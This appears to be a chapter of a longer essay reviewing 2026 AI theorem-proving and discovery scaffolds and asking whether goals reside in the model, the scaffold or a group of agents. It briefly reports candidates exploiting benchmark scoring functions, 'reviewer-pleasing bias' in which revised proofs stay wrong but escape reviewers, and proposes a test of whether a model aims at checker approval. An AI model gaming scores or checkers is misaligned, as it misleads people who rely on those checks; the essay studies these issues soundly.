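In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop, AxProverBase, one piece at a time to find out which pieces matter. They tested each stage on 100 Putnam problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 throughout.

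The experiments began with independent calls to the model, without tools or feedback. Extra calls helped on the easier problems but hardly ever on the hardest. Returning the compiler's errors to the model after each failed proof gave the largest improvement, and adding memory gave the next largest. Without memory, the model tended to repeat earlier mistakes, much as the AlphaEvolve-like systems kept restoring deleted code. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems than when it was given the last five attempts in full, and it cost 20% less. Library and web search added a smaller gain.

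AxProverBase therefore already had feedback, memory and search. Moalla and colleagues reran it and compared it with h1 on the same 100 problems, giving both systems Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69, so changing the scaffold while keeping the model and budget fixed nearly quadrupled the number of solutions. Moalla and colleagues had an obvious interest in h1 doing well, but it was ahead in all six settings they tried.

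The reasons are mostly mundane. In AxProverBase, the model makes one round of tool calls and then rewrites the whole proof, while in h1 it makes small edits to a file. Writing new text can cost up to 100 times as much as rereading text the provider has stored, so repeated rewriting uses up the budget quickly. Also, 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped because the model tried to import a part of the library that did not exist. This can't happen in h1 because its file imports the whole library from the start.

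Moalla and colleagues also tested h1 without its search tools, its ability to test fragments and its tool for inspecting definitions. It solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Almost any one of these tools was enough to recover most of the loss, so the model evidently needed some way to look things up and check them.

Even the number of turns between summaries had a large effect. Summarising after every turn gave 50 solutions and summarising after ten turns gave 72, but with up to 200 turns the total fell to 60. Moalla and colleagues suggest that very long conversations make the model less productive.

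These details can change which model appears to be better. Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer problems than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, but it solved more in h1 when both models had equal budgets.

### A case where more structure helped

*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (Li, Saha et al., 2026) reports results that are more favourable to elaborate scaffolds. The system it describes tries to narrow the known bounds on mathematical constants whose exact values are unknown. It starts from a published proof and looks for estimates that are looser than necessary.

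They illustrate the method with π. Half the perimeter of a regular polygon inside a circle of radius 1 is slightly less than π, and for a polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides the error is below κ/4ⁿ for some number κ. A proof of this can use the inequality

sin x > x − x³/c,

which leads to κ = 4/c. A rough version with c = 4 gives κ = 1. If we replace it with the sharper inequality for c = 6, κ falls to 2/3, and the rest of the argument stays as it was.

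For each real problem, Li and colleagues wrote a blueprint that lists the proof's definitions and lemmas and shows how they depend on one another. Each blueprint is partly translated into Lean. In the full framework, a planner looks for an estimate to improve, a generator rewrites the Lean code and an evaluator checks the result. All three are language models with tools.

They then restarted the work from an intermediate point with parts of the framework removed. Every version used the same main model, Claude Opus 5, and had at least as much time and output as the full framework. The two goals were to minimize a quantity in the proof about Grothendieck's constant and to maximize a lower bound for Korenblum's constant.

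| Version | Grothendieck quantity | Korenblum bound |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.35646 |
| Full framework | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
| Basic agent | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| Best of many independent answers | 0.071 | No improvement |
| Full framework without the blueprint | No improvement | No improvement |

Li and colleagues also gave the basic agent three times the budget on Korenblum's constant, and it reached 0.35653, still short of the full framework's result. They ran each version only once per constant, so we can't tell how much of any difference was due to luck, although a gap as large as the one on the Grothendieck quantity is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

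The result is consistent with h1's, because the two studies mean different things by "basic agent" and "simple loop". Li and colleagues' basic agent had no tools and made one model call per round, after which the scaffold compiled the answer and returned the outcome. On the Grothendieck problem, it proposed the same key change as the full framework, but each failed build required another complete model call, and it finished the change only at the end of its budget. A loop like h1, in which the model can fix small errors as it goes, might have done much better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving a model tools and quick feedback than for dividing the work between a planner and a generator.

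People supplied the blueprint, and nothing improved without it. On Korenblum's constant, the system without a blueprint wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean and used up its budget trying to reconstruct the missing argument. Similarly, in some AlphaEvolve experiments, a hint about the right size of answer changed what the system found. In both cases, comparing the scaffold with the model alone would miss a large human contribution.

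Structure imposed by humans can also limit a search. The full framework's main run raised the lower bound for Korenblum's constant from 0.3554 to 0.356565 by refining one existing proof. Wikström has since raised it to 0.4263 with a different method.

### Why there is no fixed share

How much the scaffold contributes depends on the model, and vice versa. Suppose a weak model solves 20 problems in a poor scaffold and 70 in a good one, while a strong model solves 60 in the poor scaffold and 90 in the good one. Changing both raises the total from 20 to 90. If we improve the scaffold first, it accounts for 50 of the 70 extra solutions and the model for 20. If we improve the model first, it accounts for 40 and the scaffold for 30. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because the good scaffold helps the weak model more than the strong one.

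In real experiments, even which model does better can depend on the scaffold. Requena and colleagues conclude that more powerful models gain the most from the right scaffold. In Moalla and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed Gemini 3 Flash in one scaffold, but Gemini gained enough from a better scaffold to overtake it.

The findings about Nexus fit the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve the nine problems with either the full version or the basic agent, while weaker models failed in the basic agent. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro needed at least a loop that compiled its proofs and returned the errors, and on problem 125 the full version succeeded five times as often. How much the scaffold contributes therefore depends on which scaffold we take as the baseline, which problems we test and how capable the models are at the time.

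The comparisons can still help a mathematician with a particular model and budget choose a scaffold. For simple loops in Lean, the evidence favours small edits, immediate feedback, a way to look things up and occasional summaries. It is less clear that these lessons apply to AlphaEvolve's problems, because Lean's error messages show where a proof fails, while a circle packing gets only a numerical score, which doesn't show where to improve it.

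### Credit for success does not locate a goal

Knowing exactly how much each part contributed to a proof would not tell us which part, if any, was trying to prove the theorem, because a part can contribute a lot without having a goal. Without its lookup and testing tools, h1 lost 20 of its 69 solutions, but nobody would say that a library search is trying to prove theorems.

Persistence seems more closely tied to having a goal, since MIRI's argument relies on systems that keep pursuing their target after setbacks. Yet in these systems much of the persistence comes from the scaffold. Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave it h1's prompt and Lean tools, and h1 solved 83 with the same model. One reason for the remaining gap is that in Claude Code the model could stop without getting its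 proof checked, or give up after a rejection. In h1, a rejection starts another round even if the model would have given up.

The instructions matter too. The detailed prompts in h1 tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and they tell the model that writes the summaries not to endorse a decision to give up. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with these prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, where every attempt had the same spending limit. People added the instructions to persist because the model did not reliably do so on its own.

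After a rejection, the scaffold can only restart the work. The model still has to abandon one approach to the proof and think of another. Under the definition of goal-directedness used so far, adapting counts as much as persisting. The system as a whole does both, with the scaffold responsible for much of the persisting and the model for most of the adapting.

Removing parts of a system can show what its success depends on, but two models with the same success rate might have different goals. To find out what a model is aiming at, an experimenter would have to change the target. For example, they could leave the theorem in the file as it is and secretly make the checker accept only proofs of a different one. A model that aimed to prove the stated theorem would have no reason to abandon a correct proof, while one that aimed for the checker's approval would start looking for whatever the checker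 accepts.

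## What changes when the model directs the search itself?

In AlphaEvolve, a model's plan lasts beyond its reply only if the search rule happens to select the program that contains it. In AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues replace the search rule with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results over many successive calls. The agent both decides which past attempts to build on and writes the next candidate.

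### A session in AgentDiscover

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a folder that holds the current program and any tools or notes from earlier work. A server outside the sandbox runs the scoring function and keeps a database of everything the search has submitted. The agent can read the database with any query, but it can write to the database only through a few fixed commands that register an idea, submit a candidate or record a lesson.

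The database links each candidate to the idea behind it and to the earlier candidates it came from, so the agent can imitate a classical search rule with a single query. For example, a query for the best candidate under each idea returns roughly what MAP-Elites would keep. The agent can decide at each choice whether to follow such a rule.

Suppose a new session starts on the fifteen-circle puzzle. The agent asks for the best candidate under each idea. It gets a four-by-four grid with a rearranged corner, which scores about 1.881, and a three-by-three grid with small circles in the gaps, which scores about 1.859. It judges that grids are close to their limit, so it writes a small program that moves circles freely and runs it from several starting layouts. None of these trials counts as a submission. When one looks good, the agent names the idea behind it and its parents, predicts its score,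 and submits it.

The server then runs a copy of the candidate in a separate environment, so the agent never has access to the scoring function's files. Farahbakhsh and colleagues still had to correct several benchmark scoring functions that candidates could exploit. The server's reply, which they call a steering message, gives the score, the agent's prediction and the distance to the target. It also includes advice to refine what shows promise, or to change idea if stuck. Fixed code assembles this message, so people still supply some general advice about searching.

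A session ends when the agent reaches a limit on time or submissions, or earlier if it decides that it has stalled. From the fifth candidate on, the server may send a message that a fresh session would cost less, because every call rereads a growing conversation. The agent records a lesson, and the scaffold starts a new agent with an empty context but the same folder and database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect the new agent to find new ideas more easily because it is not anchored to the old one's reasoning. In one run, every improvement came right after a reset. Across all their experiments, a reset after a long stall raised the chance of a new best score. But the agent often chooses when to stop, so the sessions that ended may have differed in other ways from those that continued.

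Compared with AlphaEvolve, the decisions have moved like this:

| Decision | AlphaEvolve | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, target and scoring function | People | People |
| Budget and internet access | People | People |
| Which past candidates to read and build on | Search rule | Model |
| Which experiments to run before submitting | No such step | Model |
| When a candidate is ready for scoring | Scaffold, after every reply | Model |
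| When to change direction | No explicit decision | Model, with advice that people wrote |
| When to start with a fresh context | Scaffold, at every call | Model, within limits that people set |
| What to remember | Scaffold | Scaffold stores candidates and scores; model adds ideas, lessons and tools |

### What the scores show

AgentDiscover has a clear lead on a task that Anthropic published as a take-home test. The task is to reduce the number of clock cycles that a program needs to walk through a tree on a simulated processor. With Claude Opus 5 and $100 of model fees, AgentDiscover got the program down to 960 cycles. The next best system, EvoX, reached 1,098. AgentDiscover had already reached 1,016 cycles after spending $25, which no other system matched with $118.

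EvoX is only partly a fixed search, since it can replace its search rule during a run, within a range its designers set. CORAL, another system in which the model directs the search, came behind EvoX with 1,148 cycles. Letting the model direct the search was therefore not enough to beat the best conventional scaffold. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to how AgentDiscover manages its context, including the resets and the database.

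The mathematical improvements are much smaller. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound in the inequality about sums, known as the first autocorrelation inequality, to 1.5032. AgentDiscover lowered it to 1.50274 and CORAL to 1.50282. AgentDiscover's result led a public leaderboard on 3 October 2026. Both systems could search the web on this problem, so they may have started from published constructions. Every figure in these comparisons comes from a single run, so the 0.00008 difference between the two systems could easily be luck, though the gap of 138 cycles is less likely to be.

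Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a stronger model would also improve the search, but this remains untested. Testing it would require running several models on the same task in both kinds of scaffold, and they say they have not varied the model on a fixed task.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had earlier used the same processor task with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which allows a rough comparison. With Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve's fixed search went from 2,740 cycles to 1,174, and CORAL went from 1,350 with one agent to 1,148. If anything, the fixed search gained more from the better model. But the two studies used different budgets and settings, and CORAL had less room to improve because each further cycle is harder to remove than the last.

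### Freedom within a step and freedom between steps

Unlike a proposer, a coding agent can test and repair a candidate before submitting it, and it may also be able to choose where the search goes next. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system whose coding agent can test and repair candidates but has only a little control over where the search goes. A fixed rule with five islands picks the parent, usually from the top fifth by score. The agent then decides how to change the parent and how to test the result.

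Ishibashi and colleagues compared Vesper with OpenEvolve on the 26-circle puzzle, giving both the same model and 40 million tokens. Vesper reached 2.63599 with 452 candidates, while OpenEvolve reached 2.54142 with 1,510. Vesper's tokens cost more, but OpenEvolve also fell short in a comparison that used a related model and gave both systems the same amount of money.

CORAL and AgentDiscover, which let the model choose the parent as well, both reach 2.6360 on this puzzle, matching Vesper's score to four decimal places. They used a different model, and such a well-studied problem may leave almost no room for improvement. Still, most of the improvement here seems to come from the agent's ability to run and fix its code, and very little from its control over the direction of the search.

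Vesper's agent could also query a database of past attempts. This brought no clear benefit over two runs per setting. In one setting, the best score was 2.6311 with the database and 2.63599 without it. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that reading the history took tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates.

History helped much more in Meta-Harness, a system in which the model designs scaffolds for other models. The agent browses a folder with the code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold, with no set rule for choosing parents. In one demanding run, it read a median of 82 files per round. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied what the agent could see while it designed scaffolds for classifying texts. The median scaffold was 34.6% accurate when the agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 50.0% when it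 saw the full records. History may have been much more useful here than in circle packing because a full record shows where a scaffold went wrong, whereas a packing's score doesn't show which circle to move.

CORAL gives the model about as much control as AgentDiscover does, but without resets. The agent keeps notes and "skills" (reusable procedures and scripts) in ordinary files, which serve as its memory. The scaffold regularly interrupts the agent, then resumes the same conversation with a reminder. It asks for a note on what happened after every score, and asks the agent to organise its notes after every ten. After five scores without improvement, it tells the agent to try something fundamentally different. These reminders do part of the job of the search rule that Qu and colleagues had removed, but as advice. They added the reminders because agents could get absorbed in small adjustments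 and forget to use their notes.

When Qu and colleagues stopped the agent from writing notes and skills, its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles, and it also did worse on two other tasks. This is good evidence that the notes and skills the model saved were useful, but not that the model chooses past attempts better than a fixed rule would. Qu and colleagues say the effect of that choice is difficult to isolate and leave it for later work.

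### Is the model planning the search?

In AgentDiscover, the model is meant to plan the search, but nobody has measured how much planning it does. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say they have not analysed which search strategies the agents use, or whether the agents rediscover classical rules or invent new ones. An agent with full control over a search might still do no more than repeatedly edit the best program.

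The agent has to predict each score before it submits, so the database already contains much of what an analysis would need. A simple check would compare these predictions with a crude forecast, such as that every candidate will score the same as its parent. If the agent's predictions were no better than that, its choices could hardly depend on predicting scores accurately.

A stricter check would look for cases where the agent submits a candidate that it expects to score below its parent, then builds on it to pass the previous best. A pattern of such cases would be strong evidence of planning across several steps. Some might never appear in the database, however, because the agent can also work through bad intermediate versions in its sandbox.

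The most detailed evidence for now is Lee and colleagues' published log of Meta-Harness trying to improve a scaffold that solved 64.4% of a set of programming tasks. Its first two candidates changed different parts of the control code but used the same new prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the model wrote that the prompt was probably to blame and that it had confused the effects of two changes. It restored the old prompt, kept two of the code changes, and got 63.3%. Three more attempts at changing the control code and the prompt also scored below the original. The model then observed that all six failures had altered something that already worked, so it decided only to add something. Its seventh candidate, which collected information about the computer before the task began, was the best so far.

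The third candidate looks like a step in a plan, since the model chose it partly to learn more about the first two. A proposer in a fixed loop could do this only if the search rule happened to show it both failures. But the model was not very good at predicting results. It gave plausible reasons for the early changes, but none of the first six candidates beat the original. The log covers one run that the researchers selected and includes only the model's written reasoning, so it is a good example of how a model could plan a search but weak evidence of how often this happens.

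### What carries the aim across a reset?

Within a session, an agent can keep pursuing a target for hours because its earlier calls remain in its context. A reset erases that context, yet the agent pursues the same target in the next session. There are four obvious explanations.

- The task file, which the scaffold writes afresh for every session, tells the agent that beating the target is the purpose of the run.
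- The database and the folder contain scores, lessons and tools from sessions that pursued the target.
- The server repeats the target and the remaining gap after each submission.
- The model has the same weights in every session, so any disposition it acquired in training survives the reset.

The first three belong to the scaffold. The disposition could be very general, such as a tendency to follow the instructions in a task file or to raise whatever number is displayed, or it could be specific, such as a habit of maximising the sum of radii whenever a problem involves circles and squares.

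Most likely, the scaffold supplies the target and the model supplies a general tendency to pursue targets it is given. If people replaced the task file, the database and the scoring function with those for another problem, the same model would presumably start work on that problem. CORAL's experiment without notes also suggests that the aim is separate from saved knowledge. Without notes, the agent ended with a worse program but still cut the count from 147,734 cycles to 1,601. However, its context was never erased, so it could have kept the aim there.

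Ordinary runs cannot show where goal-directedness resides, because the task file, the records and the server all point to the same target. An experimenter would have to give them different targets. Farahbakhsh and colleagues already have a suitable method, which they call forking. They copy the database and folder at the end of a session, change one thing, and let the original and the copy continue. They used it to test a second model, the meta agent, which reads the transcripts of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. With its advice, the next session beat the previous best within two candidates in 73% of 15 forks, compared with 33% without it. The meta agent was a stronger model than the searcher, which may explain part of the benefit. But the result shows that text left between sessions can change what a new session achieves.

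To find out where the goal resides, the experimenter could run several sessions that maximise the sum of the circles' radii and then fork the search. In each fork, one source of the goal would switch to maximising the smallest radius. The two targets favour different layouts, because a packing with a large total can include some tiny circles.

| Change at the reset | Result that would locate the aim there |
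|---|---|
| Only the task file names the new target | The first candidate already favours a large smallest circle |
| Only the database and folder are rewritten for the new target | The first candidate favours a large smallest circle despite the task file |
| Only the server scores and reports the new target | The agent switches after the first reply |
| No source names any target | The agent still maximises the sum |

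The first candidate matters most, because the agent writes it before the server has replied. The last row needs a control. If the agent still maximised the sum without a stated target, it might have a specific disposition, or it might have found a trace of the old aim in a leftover tool. The experimenter could repeat this fork after sessions that had pursued only the smallest circle. If the agent maximised the sum after both kinds of session, that would show a disposition. If it continued whatever the earlier sessions had been doing, it would be relying on a trace.

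None of the four papers on these systems reports an experiment like this, and such an experiment would miss any disposition that appears only in other circumstances. But if the first row is right, a person could change the system's goal between sessions by editing a few lines of text.

### Famous results from general models

AgentDiscover's prompts and much of its set-up are public. Companies and individuals credit the best-known mathematical results of 2026 to general-purpose models, but outsiders know far less about how people and models produced those results.

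Adamczewski lists several results. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems.

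Adamczewski points out that the prompts and interactions behind these results are unpublished, and that outsiders don't know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. The people involved were probably skilled mathematicians who could have steered the work. This doesn't affect whether the results are correct, since anyone can check an explicit counterexample, but it means we can't tell whether the model chose its own direction, followed a person's, or ran inside an elaborate scaffold.

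His own experiment is less dramatic but much better documented. In a simple agent loop with a limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 open conjectures about integer sequences. So the model that Alpöge credits can settle some open questions without a mathematician's guidance, although most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable version. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified a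 day later that the formal statement and the proof were correct, after using several independent proof checkers. Their certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself, while Alpöge also claims a more general version.

The proof's correctness is thus well supported, although Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reported that specialists did not understand how the proof worked when it appeared. The division of labour is less certain, because the main evidence for it is Alpöge's own account, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, but one step of that proof fails for whole numbers. He says he replaced that step with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had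 to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

Alpöge also said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The article adds that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude. None of this coverage describes a scaffold. Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, has an obvious interest in the credit Claude receives, and he published the proof the day after the company's stock market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it.

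In this case, at least Alpöge clearly held the goal. Clubic reports that the problem had obsessed him since childhood, and he worked on it with Claude for months. Claude may have supplied most of the decisive mathematics but still depended on him to bring it back to the problem each day. Or it may have run for weeks with hardly any direction. The session logs would show who chose each new line of attack and who restarted the work after a failure.

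## Where is the goal when many models work together?

In AgentDiscover, a person could probably redirect the search by editing one task file. Other systems split a research project among many agents and give each different instructions. One agent might only check references while another only writes code, so an agent can do its part without being told what the project is for.

### How the AI co-mathematician divides a project

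The AI co-mathematician is a Google DeepMind workbench in which a mathematician directs a hierarchy of Gemini agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) explain it in *AI co-mathematician* with a version of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get round the corners of a corridor. Here the corridor turns both left and right, and the user wants to prove an upper limit on the shape's area.

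The user talks to one agent, the project coordinator. It asks whether the user hopes to show that a known shape is the best possible or just to prove any new limit. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals. The user can change the wording, and work begins only after the user approves the goals.

The project coordinator then opens a workstream for each goal: finding earlier proofs, writing a program that can compute limits, and running the search. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which receives the research question, its goal and any extra instructions. This coordinator can search the literature, run code or create more agents, such as one that writes a program or one that attempts a proof with Gemini Deep Think.

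The agents send each other messages and write their work to a shared file system. The third workstream can therefore use the program from the second, and later agents can read about failed attempts.

Fixed rules limit what an agent can declare finished. A coding agent's program must pass its tests and satisfy a reviewer agent. Each workstream ends with a report that several reviewers must all approve. If they don't, the workstream coordinator can refer the dispute to the project coordinator, and the user sees a warning that the report is unfinished. The user can intervene at any time. In the sofa example, the search is too slow, so the project coordinator asks the user for a better way to rule out cases.

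The system can also run without a person. Epoch AI tested it on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-style problems. The developers removed the opening conversation, made "solve the problem" the only goal and set a 48-hour limit. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record in May 2026 that newer models have since passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had solved 19% in Epoch AI's standard scaffold. Unlike the co-mathematician, that scaffold limits how much text a model can process, so some of the improvement may come from extra computing.

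### Aletheia's three roles

Aletheia, also from Google DeepMind, has a much simpler structure. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and a verifier checks it for flaws. If the solution needs only minor fixes, a reviser makes them and returns the solution to the verifier. Once the verifier finds a solution correct, the system outputs it. All three roles use the same model, Gemini Deep Think, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Aletheia can also report that it failed to solve a problem, which Google DeepMind (2026) credits with saving researchers' time.

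In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians quickly narrowed these down to 27, which experts then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, and the other 200 received these grades:

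| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Two of the four new answers settled a whole problem, and the other two each settled part of one. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own. They had earlier counted nine new answers, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions.

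Aletheia has done better on a smaller test. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, and a majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six of them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). For each lemma, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the better of two runs.

### When the judge is a model

Aletheia's verifier is a language model, so nobody can read its full standard the way a user can read the code of a fixed scoring function. AlphaProof Nexus also used a model to rank unfinished proofs, but it accepted a proof only if Lean verified it. Aletheia relies on the model's verdict until people check the output.

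About two-thirds of the answers the verifier passed were flawed, but the verifier may still have been fairly good. Suppose that one answer in ten is correct, and that a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of flawed ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 9 correct ones and 18 flawed ones, so two-thirds of the answers it passes are flawed even though it rejects four-fifths of all flawed answers. We don't know Aletheia's actual rates, because the mathematicians graded only the answers it returned as potentially correct.

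Revision gives a flawed argument more chances to pass. If five successive drafts are all flawed and each has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each pass 20% of flawed drafts, all three would pass the same flawed draft 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they all missed the same flaws. Reviewers built on the same model probably miss some of the same flaws.

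Zheng and colleagues observed a similar problem, which they call "reviewer-pleasing bias", in the co-mathematician. When an agent cannot repair an argument, repeated revision sometimes produces a version that is still wrong but whose errors the reviewer can no longer detect. They say this is relatively rare. The loop continues until the reviewer stops objecting, so this can happen even if no agent wants to deceive anyone.

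A fixed checker would not have prevented all of Aletheia's failures. Fifty of its 63 technically correct answers addressed the wrong reading of a problem, usually because nobody had given it the database's definitions. Lean would still accept a proof of the wrong statement. People's standards also vary. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth thought one step relied too loosely on "standard" theorems, and they could not settle the disagreement.

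Using a model as the judge also changes where to look for the goal. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs, people write the code that defines success. In Aletheia, people state the problem, but the verifier's weights partly determine what counts as a solution.

### Agents without a coordinator

Einstein Arena has a fixed standard but no assigned roles. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a public website where anyone's agent can work on open problems. Each problem has a scoring function that agents can download, a leaderboard of the best solutions, and a forum. Between March and May 2026, agents set new records on 11 of the 15 listed problems.

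One of these was the kissing number in eleven dimensions, for which AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 balls. The agents tried to fit 594. Their score was the total overlap between balls, so a valid arrangement would score zero. Several agents made small improvements to one arrangement, but its score stayed at about 0.156. Then an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others refined it. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimise. It then rounded certain numbers describing the arrangement that were almost whole, and obtained an exact solution.

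Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this result to 604 balls. The agents found that the arrangements for 594 to 600 balls shared a core of 496, and they added 108 balls to that core in a new pattern to reach 604.

Bianchi and colleagues present this as decentralised discovery, and the 594-ball result supports that description fairly well. The later step to 604 was less spontaneous, because the researchers asked for it. The people who run the agents don't have to register, so we can't tell how much they steered the work. The published family tree of solutions is partly a guess, because it links each submission to the most similar earlier one, which may not be the one the agent used.

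More than one agent contributed to the 594-ball arrangement, but the group need not have had an aim of its own. Each agent was apparently trying to improve its own score, and the record improved as a result. The agents also had competing interests, since posting a useful method could help a rival take first place. The website kept them all working on the same problem by publishing one scoring function and the best solutions so far.

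### Can a group have an aim that no member has?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures for forming plans and carrying them out. A crowd waiting for a bus can't meet them, even if everyone wants the same bus, because it has no such procedures.

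Their main reason for thinking that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes comes from voting. Suppose that a proof is correct only if all three of its lemmas are correct, and that each reviewer doubts a different lemma:

| | Lemma 1 | Lemma 2 | Lemma 3 | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Reject |
| Reviewer B | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Reject |
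| Reviewer C | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Reject |
| Majority | Correct | Correct | Correct | Reject |

The majority's judgments contradict each other. If the group votes on the lemmas and draws the logical conclusion, it accepts a proof that every reviewer rejects. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgments for every combination of views if it gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions the same way. A group's goals can also be inconsistent if its members vote separately on the parts of a plan.

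The co-mathematician avoids this problem because every reviewer must approve the whole report. But when approval must be unanimous, the group may never reach a verdict. Zheng and colleagues say that some reviews became endless cycles of revision and rejection, in which the reasoning got steadily worse.

List extended the account to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He treats corporations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent, and tentatively argues that both could, under certain conditions, bear responsibility for what they do. A team of models resembles both, since it is an AI system with the structure of an organisation.

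But neither Google system clearly has an aim that all of its members lack. If Aletheia's generator is trying to do anything, it is trying to solve the same problem as the whole system. In the co-mathematician, a coding agent may be given only its own task, but the project coordinator and every workstream coordinator receive the research question. Carlsmith's imaginary company, which aims at lawful profit although none of its modules does, is a better example of a group-level aim.

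### Correcting and replacing the members

If several models working together have a goal, they should be able to correct one that drifts away from it. The best example from the co-mathematician comes from the mathematician Marc Lackenby, who used it on an open question about finite groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. A list of rules called a presentation can define a group. The question was whether every finite group has a presentation in which removing any one rule would make the group infinite.

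One workstream found two presentations without this property. Its coordinator recognised that they did not answer the question, because the same group can have other presentations, but decided to stop there and offer a sharper conjecture. A reviewer agent then spotted a way to prove the original conjecture, so the workstream changed course and wrote up a proof. A reviewer found a gap in it, and Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, so the answer to the question is yes.

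The reviewers brought the work back to a question that one member was about to leave unanswered. This was a single success that the developers chose to publish, and a person completed the proof. The same review process can also move an agent away from the aim by rewarding an argument that merely looks correct, which is called reviewer-pleasing bias.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) translates research papers into Lean, and correcting drift is central to its design. During this work, a long-running agent may start proving valid statements that no longer lead to the paper's theorem. One agent drafts the outline. Another, which cannot edit anything, checks that the main theorems still match the statements that people supplied. A third repairs any mismatch, and others prove the individual lemmas. Every change must also pass a check by a fixed program before it enters the shared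 file.

In three runs on two papers, LeanMarathon formalised all seven target theorems, while a commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems may differ in many ways besides the number of agents, so this is only weak evidence that dividing the work prevents drift.

A group's aim should also survive a change of members, as a university's purpose can survive the departure of all its original staff. But survival alone is weak evidence of group agency, since even a to-do list can outlast the people who work through it. Replacing the agents in LeanMarathon with fresh copies should make little difference, because the shared file holds all the lasting mathematical work and people set the target theorems. Einstein Arena would pass this test too. If every agent left, new ones could download the same problems and continue from the best solutions.

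An aim can also be stored without guiding any decisions. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a scaffold has to rebuild an agent's identity from stored text for every call. They distinguish between the parts of an identity each appearing at some point during a period and all appearing at once. For example, one call might contain only the goal of proving a theorem, and the next only the rule against changing the theorem's statement. The records would then contain the whole aim, but no single call would have used all of it.

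Replacing the members with a different model is a harder test, especially if one member is the judge. If Aletheia's verifier became more lenient while every prompt stayed the same, the stated aim would still be to solve the problem, but the system would accept arguments it used to reject. In Einstein Arena, replacing every agent would not change the standard, because the scoring function is not one of the agents.

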